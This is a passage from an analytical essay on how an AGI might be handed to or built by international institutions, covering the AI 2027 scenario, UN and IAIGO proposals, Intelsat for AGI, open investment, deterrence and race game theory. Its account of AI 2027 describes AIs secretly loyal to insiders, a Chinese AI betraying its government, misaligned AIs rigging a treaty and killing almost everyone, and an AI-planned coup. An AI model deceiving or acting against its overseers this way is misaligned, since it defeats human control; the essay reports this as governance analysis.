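Once the states had agreed on a charter, the builder could send the AGI's weights to the new institution quickly. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, the leading company's weights are a file of several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Because a file that size is easy to copy and store, the institution would find it very hard to confirm that the builder had kept no copy.

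The charter would also have to give the institution enough data centres to use the system. A builder that kept its own data centres could train a replacement, so the charter would have to either transfer the builder's large clusters to the institution or put them under inspection. The institution would probably need the builder's engineers as well, at least until its own staff understood the system.

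The charter could make the institution the AI's lawful operator, but the AI must also be trained to obey the institution. Developers write documents that set out how a model should behave and then train the model to follow them. In *AI 2027*, such a document appears to place company executives at the top of the chain of command. A committee of executives and officials later takes charge and adopts two rules that a global institution could copy. The full committee must approve any change to the document, and every member can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others.

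The scenario also describes how such rules could fail if a few insiders trained an AI to be secretly loyal to them and had it train its successors in the same way. A builder that did this could hand over the weights, the data centres and the legal title and still control the system. The institution would therefore need to inspect the training process as well as the finished system, and perhaps retrain the system before using it.

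### A gift from the builder

In the simplest handover, the builder gives up its AGI voluntarily. It might do so to avoid an attack, or because its leaders think no company or country should have so much power. MacAskill adds that leaders may be uneasy about an intelligence explosion that could remove them from office, and that they are motivated by ideology as well as national interest. The builder would choose the recipient and could propose the terms. Whether it would keep a promise to give AGI away is a separate problem.

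OpenAI has discussed global control of AI for years without promising to hand over its AGI to a global institution. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that superintelligence, which they defined as far more capable than AGI, would need special treatment. They suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, which resembles building AGI jointly, or that developers could agree to limit how much AI improves each year.

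They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. This new body would have authority over every project above some level of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. Developers would still own their projects. They wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI, though they did not yet know how to arrange this. In *Surviving SuperIntelligence*, Koetsier notes that a later OpenAI white paper also recommends global governance, and mentions the cynical reading that the company is managing its image.

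In 2017, according to an investigation by *The New Yorker* that Futurism summarises, an ethics adviser at OpenAI suggested an international body that would cooperate on AI safety to prevent an arms race. Brockman instead mused about playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps through a bidding war for the technology. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who compared the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which it becomes dangerous for a country not to fund the company.

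OpenAI says that nobody took such a plan seriously and that staff only discussed broad ideas for encouraging nations to cooperate. *The New Yorker* says it reviewed documents from the time and that the plan was real. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier said in an interview that several people had told him about a bidding-war scheme (Al-Sibai, *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*). That is hearsay, but it supports the claim that the idea circulated. An auction would also have let a builder hand over AGI, but to the highest bidder.

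### A transfer under pressure

Other states could instead pressure the builder into an agreement. MacAskill argues that even a confident front-runner gains from talks that make theft, a cut in supplies or a pre-emptive strike less likely. A small country that makes a vital part for AI chips could have more influence than a large one that makes nothing the builder needs.

The threats work only after governments start to care about AGI and before the builder can ignore such pressure, which is why MacAskill's trigger falls between those two points. Pressure also gives the builder a reason to cheat. If Arvia gives up its system only because Belmar has aimed missiles at its data centres, Arvia will want to keep a hidden copy in case Belmar makes further demands. If Arvia thinks Belmar is bluffing, the threat may lead to the war that the institution was supposed to prevent.

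### A settlement that AI systems negotiate

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario with two endings, which branch from a decision in October 2027, after staff at the American company OpenBrain find signs that their best model is working against them. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds safer ones. The president closes the five other leading American projects and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, which then controls half of the world's AI compute.

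That December, American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, an international inspectorate and a merger of their research into one project, but choose none of them. Neither government wants to look weak, and neither believes that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. In July 2028, when both countries have superhuman AI, the Chinese system secretly contacts the American one. It admits that it does not care about China and offers to betray it for a share of the resources in space. The American system, which is loyal to its owners, bargains with it and reports everything to the White House. The Chinese government hears only about a decoy treaty, which seems to give both countries almost everything they want.

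The two systems do not trust each other, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to uphold the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. New chips can run only treaty-compliant AI, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They do not need to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to fight and defeat its own AI systems. By about 2030, a coup planned by the AIs has overthrown the Chinese government, and countries are joining a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under American control.

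This design addresses the commitment problem because each power gives up the means to break its promise, and neither has to wait while the other holds the only AGI. It is partly joint creation, because the rivals' AIs design Consensus-1 together, and partly a handover, because both countries surrender systems they already have.

In the scenario's other ending, both countries' AIs are misaligned. They too propose a joint successor called Consensus-1, and the two countries replace their chips in a public ceremony under international monitoring. But the AIs have written the deal to serve their own goals, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. People see a successful peace treaty in both endings, and only the negotiators' hidden goals differ. Governments would therefore need a reliable way to check AI systems' goals before letting them design an enforcer, and by then the systems would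 be more capable than any human inspector.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present both endings as forecasts and endorse neither as a plan. They say the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. A follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption that one American company dominates and puts two competitors a month behind OpenBrain. Both a settlement and a handover would then involve more parties.

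In 2026, Kokotajlo's team published its actual recommendation, a verified deal between the United States and China to prevent intelligence explosions, rather than an AI-written treaty or a global institution that owns AGI. Kokotajlo describes the deal in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Each country would regulate its own companies, everyone could check what the others were doing, and other countries and companies would be allowed to catch up. The team puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo calls a monopoly on AI terrible, and that objection applies to any institution that owned the only AGI.

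### Who would receive it

People who want a human institution often look to the United Nations. In May 2025 a panel on AGI issued recommendations for the General Assembly, as Di Berardo (2025) reports in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*. Glenn chaired the panel, and its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, made up of the Assembly's former presidents, had convened it. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) likens the council to Britain's House of Lords.

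The panel wants the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four measures. An observatory would track progress and give early warnings, and a certification system would check that AGI is secure and under control. A framework convention would set shared goals and divide the benefits fairly. The panel recommends only a feasibility study for an agency, because it considers AGI far more complex to manage than nuclear technology.

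Glenn goes further in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, urging citizens to press their governments for a General Assembly session that would lead to an international AGI agency. National parliaments would set up licensing systems for AGI, and Glenn wants all this done within three years. National licences imply that developers would keep their systems under the agency's supervision. Glenn also wants the rules in place before AGI arrives. The Club of Rome article compares narrow AI to a young child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult whom parents no longer control, so AI should be shaped before it grows up.

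The United Nations has taken the more modest step of setting up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it, according to its *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

Christoph's proposed organisation, IAIGO, would have much more power, though it would not need to own an AGI system. A treaty would create it under UN auspices, and it would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development. It would also coordinate an international research programme that includes the leading existing projects, then supervise how they deploy AGI and share the benefits.

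| Plan | Main work | Would it own an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Drafts treaties during a pause | No |
| The UN panel's measures | Warnings, certification, a framework convention | No |
| Glenn's AGI agency | International supervision alongside national licences | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's inspectorate of 2023 | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment | No |
| IAIGO | Moratorium, coordinated research, supervised deployment | Its mandate does not require it |
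| Bullock's agency | Control of an AGI that already exists | In effect, yes |

IAIGO comes closest of the UN proposals to an institution that could take over a system, so its voting rules matter. Countries with advanced AI would get 100 base votes each, middle-tier countries 50 each and the rest 25 each, while companies and civil society groups would share 200. Leading countries would get extra votes for their technological contributions, and middle-tier countries for their population. If all 193 UN members joined, with only the United States and China in the top tier and 40 countries in the middle, the two powers would together hold about 3 per cent of the votes before the extras.

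Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, and no member or coalition could hold more than 40 per cent. That cap can only apply to standing blocs, since any two-thirds majority is itself a coalition with more than 40 per cent. The Executive Council would have no vetoes, because Christoph blames them for deadlock in the UN Security Council. Smaller states would probably find this fairer than MacAskill's convention. But a country that had just built AGI would be handing it to a body that could outvote it on every question, whereas Forethought's draft for a joint project gives the United States a majority.

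Christoph expects the powers to join because they would share in the leadership and the benefits, and compares their position to a stag hunt. In that game, each hunter does best by helping to catch a stag if the others cooperate too, but a hunter who does not trust the others settles for a hare. The comparison fits countries that have yet to build AGI and fear a race, but not a country that has built it and so already has the stag. IAIGO would also take five to seven years to become fully operational, while Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will take over all AI research by the end of 2028. To hand over AGI "right after" it appears, governments would have to start building the institution well before AGI existed.

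## Alternatives to both routes

Some people doubt that the great powers will build AGI together or hand it to a global institution in time. Others do not want a single global project. Their plans range from a joint venture of American allies to a world in which several developers keep each other in check.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill prefers an allied project that starts under temporary rules. He calls it Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought published the plan in January 2026. Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill admits that this group is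 unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Members would need its approval for any run of their own above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, and would have to let inspectors check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. The project's larger runs would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because they would also give the project a longer lead, and so more freedom to stop and start.

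The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Half of that 10 per cent would be divided equally among these countries and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

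Votes are allocated by equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether a country is in good standing, and how to enforce or amend the treaty. The same rule applies to limits on the AI's instructions. These limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

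If all the equity voted, the United States would need another 14⅔ percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders have 15, so it would need nearly all of their votes unless later investors or countries in good standing made up the difference. If the eight held equal stakes of 1.875 points, a single refusal would leave the United States with 65.1 per cent of the vote.

In practice, some of the equity might not vote. Nobody would own the last 23 per cent at the start, and any companies that bought it would have no votes. The United States would then hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two thirds alone. It would lose that power once other countries bought slightly more than one point. Until then, the only check would be the founders' consent. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it.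 The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so whoever wrote the real treaty would have to restore it.

The plan combines elements of both routes. The founders agree before AGI exists and jointly own the project while they build it, as in joint creation, but they decide on the final form of government later, as in a handover. The treaty is interim, and the members must make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

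This delay makes it easier to start, but by the time the members negotiate, the American majority might already control a superintelligence. At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, five years would bring roughly 50 years of technological progress. The draft has no provision for a missed deadline, and the United States could block any amendment it disliked.

MacAskill leaves China off the list of founders because he presumes that the United States would not accept it, and leaves Taiwan off partly to make China more likely to join later. As an ordinary member, China could buy equity and advanced chips, vote and collect profits, but it would not count as one of the six founders whose consent a major decision needs. Even if it bought the entire 23 per cent, it would have less than half as many votes as the United States.

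China could also stay outside the project in good standing. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. With about a sixth of the world's population, it would receive roughly 1 per cent of the equity. In exchange it would have to give up its own attempt to build AGI, which is a lot to ask of a government that fears an American AGI. MacAskill grants that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he thinks it would be less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

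The United States would join partly to share the cost. MacAskill writes that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The country would also gain foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. If it refused to join, the other founders could withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Such threats are more believable if governments expect an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a change on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case the savings would matter more to them than the threats.

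### What happened to the first Intelsat

The Intelsat precedent is encouraging in one respect, because the United States shared a technology it could have built alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the decision to the early 1960s. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, but the Americans were ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory. His government also wanted to gain influence in developing countries and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries.

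In 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global network with other nations, none of which the United States had yet consulted. The United States then negotiated with a small group of allies and avoided the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. By August 1964 it had signed interim terms with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

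Each country's votes depended on how much it expected to use the system, judged by its telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over some Europeans. On certain questions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

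Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That year the United States convened talks on definitive terms, as the interim agreement required. The members settled the text in 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, eight and a half years after the interim terms did. Under the new terms the United States lost its majority, as it had expected.

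| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1%, with a floor of 50.5% | No more than 40% | 52% if all the equity votes |
| Who runs the system | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 | Companies under contract |
| Competing systems | Members may not build them | Members may, after following a procedure | Members need approval for large training runs |

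The comparison with AGI fails on the point most important to the plan, which is whether the leading country expects its lead to shrink. In 1964, every party expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway in return for control over the early decisions. An AGI project's lead might grow instead, and Forethought concedes that the United States would then be less willing to make the same trade. Even if it agreed, it would have the least need to keep its promise when the definitive terms were due.

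Intelsat could also ignore its rival, Intersputnik. The Soviet Union set up that network in 1971, and it stayed small and did not endanger anyone. By contrast, a second AGI project might start an intelligence explosion or release a dangerous system. Intelsat later lost business to national and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Military secrecy was also easier to handle with Intelsat. Armed forces ran separate, classified satellites and left Intelsat to carry mostly civilian traffic. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from the military systems. An AGI that can design drugs can probably also plan cyberattacks, so the members could not separate civilian from military work as easily. Forethought proposes limiting full technical access to a small group of allies, which would make the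 project easier to run but give China even less reason to trust it.

Other differences help the plan. The United States did not need European technology to build satellites, but it depends on the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC to make AI chips. Its allies would have more bargaining power than they had in 1964, although they might also take longer to reach a deal. Because AGI could be so valuable, even a small stake would be worth having.

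### Selling shares in AGI to the world

A treaty may take years. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes starting with company law instead. Ordinary corporations would build AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The country where a company was based, probably the United States, would set the safety rules and could stop the company from training more advanced models until it complied.

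Bostrom's model allows for either one company or several. In the single-company version, the government helps an "AGI Corp" buy up its competitors and makes it harder for others to get chips, which could produce a single AGI project owned by shareholders. With several companies, the world would look much as it does now. Bostrom calls the whole model "basically the status quo" and proposed it for comparison with other plans, without much conviction that it was right.

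Foreign governments, including rivals, could buy shares up to a limit such as 20 per cent for each country. To reassure them, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also keep some data centres and model weights abroad. But the main safeguard would be having rich and powerful shareholders in many countries, who would lose money if a government seized the company and so would have a personal reason to oppose the seizure. Multinational companies use the same method when they build in countries with unreliable courts and bring in prominent local families as partners.

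Owning shares would not necessarily give investors much control. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares with, for illustration, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. China could own a fifth of such a company and have almost no say in what it built.

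Bostrom also defends the model as fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Ownership of the world's shares scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96. By the same method, a project that belonged equally to the citizens of the United States and China, a little over a fifth of humanity, would score about 0.78. Joint creation would be fairer than open investment on Bostrom's measure if both governments shared the benefits with their citizens.

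Bostrom's stronger argument for open investment is that it could start at once. Governments would not have to find hundreds of billions of dollars, and existing AI companies would resist it less than they would a new public competitor. An international laboratory modelled on CERN would also have trouble keeping secrets, because its staff would come from around the world. Bostrom admits that China might shut down its own projects for a joint intergovernmental one but not for an American company, even with equal shares. He thinks it quite unlikely that both powers would shut down their projects. Until that changes, he expects foreign shareholdings to make rivals race only a little less hard.

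The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the model's conditions in *AI #132 Part 2*. He found that companies do develop AI and that people can buy shares in at least some of them, but he saw neither the stronger corporate governance nor the government framework for responsible development that Bostrom also wants. He also asked how anyone would make the shares secure. Others doubt that even the United States could credibly promise not to seize an AGI company. Bostrom replies that investors still buy large amounts of American debt, which suggests they trust the country to honour its financial promises. But a government would gain much more by seizing a superintelligence than by defaulting on its debt.

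Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objects that Bostrom's model rewards the founders and early investors of AI companies for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that governments do not now tax people for creating such risks, and that it may be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the incentives of the time. The model is compatible with higher taxes on AI profits, but not with taxes close to 100 per cent. Bostrom intends the model only for the years before full superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink government altogether, perhaps with superintelligent advisers.

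### Several projects under common rules

Bostrom leaves the number of companies open, but Forethought's 2024 note on the Western projects tentatively favours keeping several, because a merger would concentrate power. The note adds that competition can harm safety but can also improve it, for instance when companies publish safety research to appear responsible. Regulation could restrain the worst of the racing without a merger.

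Forethought disagrees with people who expect a merger anyway because training will become too expensive for more than one project. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the income and both make a profit. Governments will want to be closely involved for national security reasons, but they can get what they need through contracts, as they do with arms manufacturers.

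A more serious difficulty is that one project might start an intelligence explosion and get far ahead of the others. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, a measure that accounts for better methods as well as more chips. If methods improve threefold a year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold gain takes about two years, so a rival with as many chips would start no more than about two years behind. During an intelligence explosion, the rival might match what had been the leader's best model within weeks and still be unable to catch up, because the leader would have improved too. Each sale of weights would also create another copy that could be stolen.

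The note's argument also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. The researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and say they might change their minds if that risk, or the risk of dangerous technology spreading, were higher. They would also reconsider if only a single project could protect its model weights. They see a bigger difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement than between having one project and having several. One compromise would be a central project limited to training base models, testing them for safety and sharing them with private companies to adapt and sell.

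### Deterring anyone from winning

These ideas mostly concern the West, and China would still have its own projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using threats to keep the peace between the two powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers.

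If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the same premise against critics, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a lasting advantage.

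Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to leaving developers alone, to a moratorium, and to a monopoly held by one country or an international body. A country that began a national crash programme would struggle to hide it, and rivals would have strong reasons to attack. That is a good objection to an American project, and perhaps to Intelsat for AGI, which Beijing might see as much the same thing. It is a weak objection to a project that includes both the United States and China.

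Deterrence could make joint creation more attractive. In the earlier example, Arvia valued racing at 56 and sharing at 66.5. If Belmar's sabotage cut Arvia's chance of winning from 70 to 30 per cent, racing would be worth 24. Arvia would also no longer feel sure of victory, which would remove one reason for refusing to share.

For the threat to work, states would need to know which projects would provoke an attack and which ordinary uses of AI would not. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to improve their cyber weapons, so that they can use those before missiles, and to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

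*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as promising but expects it to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. Mutual deterrence would slow both sides, so neither would gain an advantage. But sabotage could escalate into war, especially if developers learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks, because states could then threaten each other only with missiles. The strong security that almost every other plan calls for would therefore make this one less stable.

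Deterrence also requires a state to notice the threat in time, which is hard if, as Duettmann and colleagues warned, dangerous AI work looks much like harmless work. An intelligence explosion could begin in data centres that were serving ordinary customers the day before. By the time a rival's spies were sure of it, the AI might already have fixed the security holes they had planned to use.

### A lead for the democracies

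Another group would rather win the race by a wide margin. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out this view, often called the *entente* strategy, in 2024. Democracies would form a coalition, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to become militarily superior, and offer its benefits to countries that supported them. Amodei hoped that even their worst adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. MacAskill's plan includes a similar offer to countries in good standing, but the entente would not need a common project, because companies in the democracies could keep building separate systems.

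Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives a recent version. It says American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The United States would have to tighten its export controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The paper describes compute as the main American advantage and cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

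The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has acted, and democracies decide the rules for AI. In the other, it has left the loopholes open, and Chinese companies have used American chips to catch up. Anthropic fears the second because AI could do the work of watching and arresting people, which dictators have always needed other people to do. A government might then no longer have to worry that its police would refuse orders.

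A long lead is also supposed to make AI safer by easing the pressure on companies to hurry and on governments to put off regulation. Anthropic reports that only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety test results in 2025. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks the talks will go best when the United States is well ahead.

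Supporters of joint creation expect the reverse, since a country that is sure of winning has less reason to share. A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Forethought warns that politicians who had justified a merged American project as a way to beat China might find it harder to pause at the crucial time. The same could happen to the entente. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, because they weaken its Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse the company of stirring up fear to limit competition.

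That article describes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei considers what democracies might do with their advantage. He wants absolute bans on using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. He is less categorical about autonomous weapons, where his main worry is that too few people would control them. These limits address the fear that a winning democracy might stop being democratic, but the government with the most powerful AI would have to enforce them on itself.

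By September 2026, Amodei was putting more weight on caution. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers must slow down. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, democracies to adopt common safety standards, and both to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes the proposal as a call for laboratories and countries to cooperate. Ferguson, a historian, considers the sudden enthusiasm for slowing down irrational. Amodei's proposal still starts with the democracies, but it treats China as a participant in pacing AI as well as a rival to beat.

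### Tegmark's reply

In 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the entente strategy by arguing that the West and China are in a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in this race both sides lose if either builds an AGI it cannot control. Tegmark argued that if the West speeds up, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it, so hurrying makes it more likely that machines will take power from every government.

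He and Amodei agree that AI could take over, but they disagree about how likely that is, and the best strategy can depend on the likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back gives the democracies a 50 per cent chance of building AGI first, with a 10 per cent risk that whoever builds it loses control. Racing raises the chance to 80 per cent and the risk to 30 per cent. The democracies then end up with an AGI they can control in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent of cases if they hold back, and in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent if they race. If the risks are instead 30 per cent for holding back and 60 per cent for racing, the figures become 35 per cent and 32 per cent, so holding back is better.

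This comparison treats a Chinese AGI that people can control as no better than extinction. If such an AGI is worth more than about a third as much as a democratic one, holding back is the better choice even with the lower risks. People who expect a Chinese victory to mean permanent dictatorship may value it at less than that. Tegmark answers that they should still not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He also thinks Chinese leaders, if anything, seem more worried about extinction than Western leaders. Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite, but they describe companies, and China's leaders could be more cautious than its laboratories.

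Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular goals, such as finding new medicines or preventing road deaths. Each country would set safety standards, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to prove that they met them. For AGI, Tegmark would require a numerical guarantee that people could keep control, comparable to regulators' expectation that jet engines fail less than 0.0001 per cent of the time per hour of flight. Nobody can give such a guarantee, so the standards would in effect halt AGI in every country that adopted them.

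He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, because neither wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. They could then align their rules and press other countries to follow, so the plan does not need a treaty at the start. But it depends on both governments believing that AGI is too dangerous to build. A government that trusted its own engineers might license an AGI on weaker evidence, or build one in secret.

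Critics also complain that the word "tool" obscures the difficulty of making AI controllable. Most people would take it to mean a system that does nothing by itself, but Tegmark's definition includes any AI that people can control, even one that acts independently, so asking developers to build tools is close to asking them to build safe AI. A controllable assistant could also help someone write an uncontrollable one. Tegmark replies that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. AGI itself might have to wait another couple of decades, which he considers worthwhile.

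## Would the great powers agree before AGI exists?

Tegmark expects each government to restrain its own companies out of fear of losing control. Building AGI jointly would require more, because each government would also have to give up a race it might win and commit to a shared project with its rival. Whether the United States and China would do that depends largely on what they think the winner would get.

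### How a race can defeat itself

People who want their country to build superintelligence first usually assume that the first state to have it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that nobody should race. It focuses on superintelligence rather than AGI because a country could benefit from spreading AGI through its economy even if another country had built it first.

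Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up, or see defeat coming in time to interfere. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence by leaving rivals unable to retaliate.

A nuclear power that believed all this would have reason to attack another country's project before it succeeded, as Goldstein and Salib also warn. It might gamble that the builder would not start a nuclear war over a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to force. Better security might preserve the builder's lead by keeping spies from stealing the model weights, but a rival that could not steal them would have more reason to attack.

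The builder would be safe from attack if its rival had not realised what superintelligence could do, but then it would have nobody to race against. The builder could try to work in secret, but the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, which would be hard to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it still hoped to win the race. This case is the closest to the present, since the American lead is only a matter of months. Katzke and Futerman object that such a close race would leave neither side any time for safety.

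Even without a war, the winner might lose control of what it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that the racers' assumption makes it both worse and more probable. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's, and if it improved fast enough to outpace every rival, engineers would have little time to find new ways of controlling it. Even if the engineers kept control, the few people in command of the system could use it to stage a coup, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

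The argument is strongest against someone who expects total victory. Part of it does not apply to someone who wants only a useful lead, because a rival has less reason to bomb a country that is merely ahead. The people who decide may also give little weight to the danger of a coup. A president who expects to command the system personally might not see concentrated power as a drawback, and China's leaders do not govern a liberal democracy, so they would not be putting one at risk.

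### When holding back pays

A small game illustrates how much the choice to race depends on the value of winning. Two fictional powers, Arvia and Belmar, each choose whether to race or hold back. The payoffs are invented: each power gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Arvia thinks Belmar will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to Arvia, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, so Arvia should hold back if *p* is above 50 per cent. Game theorists call this game a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, and Christoph compares the founding of IAIGO to it.

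If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 4*p* however much Arvia trusts Belmar. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, because its dangers make racing alone worse for a state than mutual restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives the racer 0 and the other state 2. Cooperating would then be best whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text, so they have probably swapped the two numbers. If the numbers are swapped back, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could hold even if inspections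 were far from perfect.

In another of their examples, which requires much more trust, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead. It would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one.

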